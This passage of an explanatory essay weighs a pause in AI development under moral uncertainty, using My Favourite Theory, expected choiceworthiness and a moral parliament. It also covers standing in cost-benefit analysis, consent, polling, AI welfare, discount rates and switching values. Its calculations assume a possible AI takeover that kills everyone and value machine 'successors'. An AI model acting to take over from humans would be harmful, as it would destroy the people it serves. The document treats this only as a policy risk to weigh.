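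In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of My Favourite Theory in which two theories count as the same only if you are certain they will never disagree about a decision you face. *Moral Uncertainty* replies that someone might be 98 percent sure that we should give priority to the worst off, but divide that credence among 98 slightly different formulas, and have 2 percent credence in utilitarianism. Their favourite theory would then be utilitarianism, even in a case where all 98 formulas opposed it.

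Gustafsson (2022) later turned against the method for a different reason in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. Suppose you find two theories, A and B, equally likely, and you know that a new argument will soon raise one of them to 60 percent. If A gains, you will choose between a risky option, worth 5 according to A and 1 according to B, and a safe option, worth 4 according to both. If B gains, the safe option will be the same, but the risky one will be worth 5 according to B and 1 according to A.

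Under My Favourite Theory, you take the risky option whichever way the argument goes. If A is true, there is a 60 percent chance that the argument will favour A, so the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. The expected value is the same if B is true. Always taking the safe option is worth 4 under both theories, so following your favourite theory is worse by the standards of every theory you take seriously. This should trouble a government that plans to revise its AI policy as moral research advances.

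A second method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, applies expected value reasoning to moral theories. It multiplies how strongly each theory favours an option (the option's choiceworthiness) by our credence in that theory, then adds up the results. Its recommendation in this case depends on how we compare a death on the person-affecting view with a loss of V on the total view.

One natural choice is to count a life that exists today equally on both views. Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, argues that theories with enough principles in common often provide grounds for precise comparisons. The total and person-affecting views look like good candidates because both count the welfare of living people. But the minister's 35 percent credence in the total view then gives the ten-year pause an expected gain of about 0.0024V. Even if V were only the 10²³ people in one generation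 of Bostrom's biological future, the gain would be worth more than 10²⁰ lives. That far outweighs the 444 million deaths, so the minister should choose the ten-year pause.

The minister could instead put every theory on the same scale by scoring its best option as 1 and its worst as 0. The two-year pause then scores about 0.93 on the person-affecting view, 0.67 on the total view and 1 on the rights-based view. Weighted by credence, its total is about 0.85, compared with 0.55 for the ten-year pause and 0.45 for going ahead. The two-year pause now wins, even though the minister's beliefs are the same as before.

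Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. It is hardest for the rights-based view, which may not measure wrongness in lives at all. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of killing one person to save fifty, which a rights-based theory forbids and utilitarianism requires. Nothing in either theory determines which one has more at stake. Gustafsson points out a similar difficulty with average utilitarianism, which aims for the highest average welfare. If one unit of average welfare counts the same as one unit of total welfare, the average view has almost no influence on most decisions.

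High stakes can also let an improbable theory determine the decision, a problem known as fanaticism. If the rights-based view treated going ahead as infinitely wrong, even a one-in-a-million chance that the view was right would rule out going ahead. One reply in *Moral Uncertainty* is that an absolute prohibition may only rank options, not measure how much worse one is than another. If so, the minister should combine rankings instead of quantities, which would stop the prohibition from overriding every other consideration.

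### A parliament of theories

In a third method, the minister imagines a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the minister's credence in it. Bostrom (2009) proposed this as "a kind of metaphor" that he didn't think was exactly correct. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed a more definite version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes wins. Even a majority therefore has a reason to compromise, since it believes a small group of delegates might otherwise get its way.

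In the minister's parliament, the 45 person-affecting delegates initially support going ahead. The 35 total-view delegates want the ten-year pause, and suppose the 20 rights-based delegates join them. Without a deal, the delegates expect a lottery with a 45 percent chance of going ahead and a 55 percent chance of a ten-year pause. The person-affecting delegates expect the lottery to cause about 244 million more deaths than going ahead, compared with 31 million more for the two-year pause, so they prefer the two-year pause to the lottery. The total-view delegates also prefer it, because they expect it to gain 0.0045V and the lottery to gain 0.0037V. The rights-based delegates prefer it because it removes any chance of going ahead, which they consider forbidden. All three groups therefore do better by agreeing on the two-year pause.

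The minister therefore goes ahead under My Favourite Theory and pauses for two years under the moral parliament. Maximising expected choiceworthiness leads to a pause of either two or ten years, depending on how the theories are compared.

The parliament seems to produce the most sensible result, but only if a good compromise is available. If the only options were going ahead and a ten-year pause, the pause would win by 55 votes to 45, and the 444 million deaths wouldn't change that. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) develops the parliamentary idea using bargaining theory, which specifies more exactly which compromise the parties should reach.

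Newberry and Ord also admit that their parliament can be inconsistent. With three options, it might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it considers one decision at a time, it can also make a series of choices that is worse than some other series according to every theory. For example, it could renew a two-year pause four times, making a ten-year pause that the delegates would never have agreed to at the start. Considering every future decision at once would avoid this, but nobody could do it. Gustafsson finds that his objection to My Favourite Theory also applies to several other methods that avoid comparing stakes, including some that give each theory equal influence.

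As Newberry and Ord note, Nick Beckstead has shown that any approach to uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of enormous value, too timid about them, or inconsistent across different choices. Rejecting the parliament therefore doesn't automatically make it reasonable to base the whole decision on the total view's enormous numbers.

The choice of method also determines whether Barnett's reasoning works. Suppose the minister's average s could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, so that the total view doesn't settle whether to go ahead. If a life counts equally on every view, maximising expected choiceworthiness doesn't settle it either, because the possible long-run gains and losses are far larger than everything else. In the parliament, the 35 total-view delegates would have no basis for voting either way. The 45 person-affecting delegates would outvote the 20 rights-based ones, and the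 minister would go ahead, as Barnett recommends.

But that result holds only if the pause loses more living people than it saves. Ruth and Omar's two-year pause saves about 700 million more than it loses, so the person-affecting delegates would also vote for it. The minister could then support it without estimating s.

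## Whose interests and consent should count in public policy?

The minister who weighed three moral views was deciding what to believe. But a government acts for millions of people who may hold other views, and it usually has rules about whose gains and losses its officials may count.

Economists call this the question of standing. A cost-benefit analysis adds up a project's effects on only those who have standing. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, borrowed the word from law, where people with standing may bring a case to court. The difficult cases they discuss include foreigners, foetuses, criminals, future generations and nonhuman entities.

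A mistake about standing, or whose gains and losses count, can change the result of a cost–benefit analysis without anyone noticing. In *Defining Regional “Standing” for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries* (2019), the economist Leo Dobes describes a Canberra tram whose business case counted extra income tax as a benefit to the local territory, although that tax goes to Australia's national government. Analysts rarely say whose gains they are counting, and Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues find in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis* (2022) that most government agencies give them only permissive or vague guidance.

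### Residents, foreigners and machines

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the finance ministry's guide to assessing proposals, defines the social value of a project as its value to residents of the United Kingdom. If an AI takeover killed everyone in Britain, no residents would be left to benefit from anything the AIs built. An official following the definition would therefore set Ruth's s to 0 without having considered whether AIs feel anything. The zero results from limiting the analysis to UK residents, so it is not evidence about AI lives.

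The same definition leaves out most living people, which can also change whether a pause seems justified. In the earlier calculation for everyone alive today, a ten-year pause had to lower the risk of takeover by about 6.9 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. The required reduction would be about 9.1 points in an ageing country where 1 percent of people die each year, and about 4.6 points in a young country where half a percent do. These figures are illustrative. Two honest officials could therefore disagree about the same pause just because each counted only people in their own country.

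Economists have argued about whose costs and benefits a policy analysis should count. As Dobes recounts, Richard Zerbe would count only people who have access to a country's courts, so an American analysis of a polluting factory would ignore the Canadians downwind. William Trumbull would count people regardless of borders. Whittington and MacRae replied that this was unworkable because costs and benefits would have no limit. Including 10³⁸ simulated lives a century in an analysis would illustrate their concern.

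One compromise in the literature counts foreigners' interests when a treaty covers the problem or there is an accepted ethical reason to include them. AI successors might qualify on ethical grounds, but there is little agreement about what their lives would be worth. Trumbull (1990) held in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?* that the method is useful only to the extent that people broadly agree on its value assumptions.

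AIs could still matter indirectly. Some economists would let the American analysis include what Americans would pay to protect Canada from acid rain, even though it left out Canadians' own preferences. By the same reasoning, an analyst could count what living citizens would pay to have AI successors spread through space, but would also have to count what other citizens would pay to prevent it.

Unlike AIs, future people do count in government policy, but at a discount. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) set a standard rate of 3.5 percent a year. Half a percentage point was for impatience, one point was mainly for unpredictable catastrophes, and two points were because later generations are expected to be richer. For projects lasting more than 50 years, officials had to repeat the calculation without the half point for impatience. Even then, a benefit worth £1 million in 300 years counted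 for only about £3,500 today.

Using the successionist premise in public policy departs from ordinary practice in two ways, by counting beings who are neither residents nor human and by giving great weight to the very distant future. But the usual long-run argument for a pause also depends on giving the distant future great weight. Ruth can't dismiss Omar's machines on the grounds that officials never count them and then expect officials to count 10²³ humans in other galaxies at full value.

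### A taxi and a rising bridge

Even if a policy calculation counts someone's life, that person may still object to other people risking it. Häggström develops this objection in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. The driver at least asks, whereas the head of an AI company has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives the company may be risking.

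Häggström sees that the medical rule of informed consent doesn't transfer easily to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project and technological progress would end, but without a veto some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. He therefore asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood it. In his later criticism of Bostrom's paper on timing, Häggström sets the minimum at consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

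The argument does not require an estimate of s. Häggström now considers appeals to distant generations "an impractical detour" when AI might kill everyone alive by 2030. Someone who thinks successors would be as valuable as us can also accept the argument, based on the rights-based view from the minister's moral parliament.

Permission to release one AI model wouldn't cover the next. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development, and calls such a limit a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying that limit separately to each new model, because the risks accumulate. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would have a slightly less than even chance of surviving 35 of them.

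### People who die waiting

A pause also affects people who never agreed to it. If AI would have saved most of the people who die during the pause, a law that delays AI takes away their chance of survival.

One reply is that launching AI requires people's consent because it endangers them, whereas waiting does not because it only withholds a benefit. This is a good defence of a company that chooses to wait, but it is less convincing for a government ban, which stops willing developers from offering cures to people who want them.

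Drug regulators already do something similar when they keep unproven medicines from dying patients. Many people think those patients should be free to take the risk, but a drug mostly endangers the person who takes it. A superintelligence launched for the sake of an 80-year-old with cancer would put every healthy 20-year-old in the same danger, and the patient can consent only for herself.

Nobody can get everyone to agree to launching or to waiting, so it matters a great deal what happens when neither side has a majority. Suppose 45 percent of the world wants to go ahead, 45 percent wants to wait and the rest don't know. Under Häggström's minimum, which requires a majority for launching, the world waits. If a ban needed the majority instead, developers could go ahead with the same split of opinion.

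The best reason to make waiting the default is that voters can end a pause they regret, but nobody can reverse extinction. However, deaths during the pause are irreversible too, and the argument is also weaker if the pause is likely to become permanent. It therefore supports a pause that expires after two years much better than an indefinite ban.

A simple majority also ignores how much each voter stands to lose. Old people, who have the most to lose by waiting, could easily be outvoted. Children would live longest with the result but couldn't vote. No existing institution could hold a world vote, and an American election, even one fought entirely over AI, would leave out about 96 percent of the people at risk.

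Häggström's argument is strong against a few companies deciding for everyone. It is less helpful to a legislature that already has a mandate to choose, because that mandate allows it either to launch or to wait.

### What pollsters have asked

Häggström believes that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. He cites, among other sources, a February 2025 Time article about a YouGov survey of about 2,300 British adults. Sixty percent favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87 percent would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

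American surveys show similar results. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four percent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 US adults to choose between safety rules and faster development. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules.

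These are large majorities, but they fall well short of the consent Häggström wants. It is easier to agree that something dangerous should be proven safe first than to say how many deaths from disease you would accept while waiting for the proof. Gallup's question mentioned slower development but not slower cures. Britain and the United States together also have only about 5 percent of the world's population.

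The answers provide even less information about s. Someone may want to ban superhuman AI because it could kill her or take her job, or because she thinks a civilisation of machines would be worthless. Only the last reason concerns the value of successors.

A 2023 survey of US adults by the Sentience Institute, a research group, came closer to that question. It found that 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69 percent supported banning sentient AI. Those figures add up to more than 100, so some people must have supported both. The two views are consistent, because someone can think a being would deserve protection and still prefer that nobody create it.

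### When the majority is wrong

In 1959, Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections. Women couldn't vote in the referendum, and men didn't reverse the decision until 1971. Defenders of AI interests can fairly ask whether a human majority that gives AIs no standing is making the same kind of mistake. Counting more human votes wouldn't resolve this question, since AIs would still be excluded.

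Some philosophers think the question is already urgent. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic (able to pursue goals of their own in a sophisticated way), and that companies should start preparing now. The evidence about present systems is weak, but a government that waited for certainty might mistreat a very large number of beings in the meantime.

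This is a good argument for giving some weight to AIs that exist, but a much weaker one for giving weight to successors when deciding whether to pause. A conscious AI running in 2030 may have a claim against being tormented. AIs that would exist only after a takeover have no comparable claim to be created, at least on the person-affecting view. And Swiss women were asking to share power with men, which is a much easier request to grant than a request to hand over the world.

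Standing can also take forms other than a vote. Whittington and MacRae say that people or other entities may take part in the decision, or have their preferences counted if those preferences are meaningful. If they can't express preferences, analysts may count their welfare, or someone they did not choose may represent them. An AI's stated preferences are poor evidence while its developer can train it to state different ones. Giving AIs votes would be worse, since anyone with enough computers could add a million voters overnight by copying an AI. Counting an AI's welfare, or appointing a guardian to speak for it, would avoid the problem of copied voters.

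### Personhood by statute

Legislatures that have considered legal status for AIs have mostly moved to deny it. In 2022 Idaho barred artificial intelligence from being granted personhood, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. A similar law passed in Utah in 2024 forbids government bodies to recognise AI, bodies of water, plants and much else as legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or running a company.

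In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing damage they cause. Parliament wanted to settle who pays after an accident. The Commission did not take up the idea.

These measures show what some lawmakers want, and on Zerbe's view they would also settle standing, since an AI that can't go to court wouldn't count. But they don't show what an AI's life is worth. Ohio's bill, if it became law, would not change whether an AI is conscious. The law already treats companies as persons even though they feel nothing, and it doesn't give that status to dogs, which can suffer.

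### Reporting the result honestly

An analyst advising a minister on a pause can't resolve any of this, but she can avoid hiding it in a single number. US guidance on regulatory analysis is a useful precedent. The government updated it in 2023, then withdrew the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 one, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records. Under the 2003 version, agencies should focus on US citizens and residents and report effects beyond the country's borders separately. An analyst could also report effects on the long-run future separately.

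HM Treasury also requires officials to calculate switching values, the figures that key assumptions would have to reach before an option stopped being worthwhile. For a pause, the most useful switching value is the value of s at which going ahead becomes better than pausing.

The table illustrates this for the two pauses used throughout. The first five rows repeat earlier results. The last two give the switching value, first with Bostrom's ceiling of a billionth lost per year and then with a 3 percent discount rate.

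| Result | Ten-year pause, risk falls from 10% to 9% | Two-year pause, risk falls from 20% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | About 480 million more deaths | About 700 million fewer deaths |
| Long run, s = 0 | Gains 0.01V | Gains 0.1V |
| Long run, s = 0.5 | Gains 0.005V | Gains 0.05V |
| Long run, s = 1 | Loses 0.00000001V | Loses 0.000000002V |
| Long run, s = 1.1 | Loses 0.001V | Loses 0.01V |
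| Switching value of s, Bostrom's ceiling | About 0.999999 | Just below 1 |
| Switching value of s, 3% discount rate | About −6.7 | About 0.46 |

In the left-hand column, the ten-year pause is bad for people alive today, but it is good for the long run unless successors are about as valuable as we are. A minister using that column would have to choose openly between those results.

The last row shows why the analyst must state the discount rate. At 3 percent, a minister who rated successors at half our value would reject the two-year pause on long-run grounds, but with Bostrom's ceiling she would strongly support it. That row also relies on the earlier assumption that nothing worthwhile happens during the pause, which makes the pause look worse than it is.

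The British government's headline discount rate is now 3 percent. Freeman and Groom recommended that rate in June in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), and in September the Treasury said that it would lower its rate, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The University of York (2026) reports a cut from 3.5 percent to 3. But Freeman and Groom also recommend 1.5 percent for projects that protect society against severe disasters, such as pandemic preparation. If officials put a pause in that category, the two-year pause would remain worthwhile until s reached about 0.72.

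No official discount rate is well suited to a future of billions of years. For effects more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom want officials to analyse welfare explicitly instead of relying on a standard rate. For projects that affect later generations, they would also report the undiscounted gains and losses over time, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. That is the right approach here, because otherwise the choice of rate can determine the result before anyone has discussed successors. The analyst should also check for double counting. The old 3.5 percent rate already included an allowance for catastrophe, so anyone who used it and also modelled the risk of a pandemic would count part of that danger twice.

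HM Treasury expects officials to correct for optimism too, by raising their estimates of costs and delays and lowering their estimates of benefits. For a pause, that means assuming it will last longer and reduce the risk by less than its supporters hope. The developers' forecasts of cures need the same correction. British summary tables also have room for effects that nobody can price, so the analyst could add a line stating who has agreed to the risk of going ahead and who has agreed to wait.
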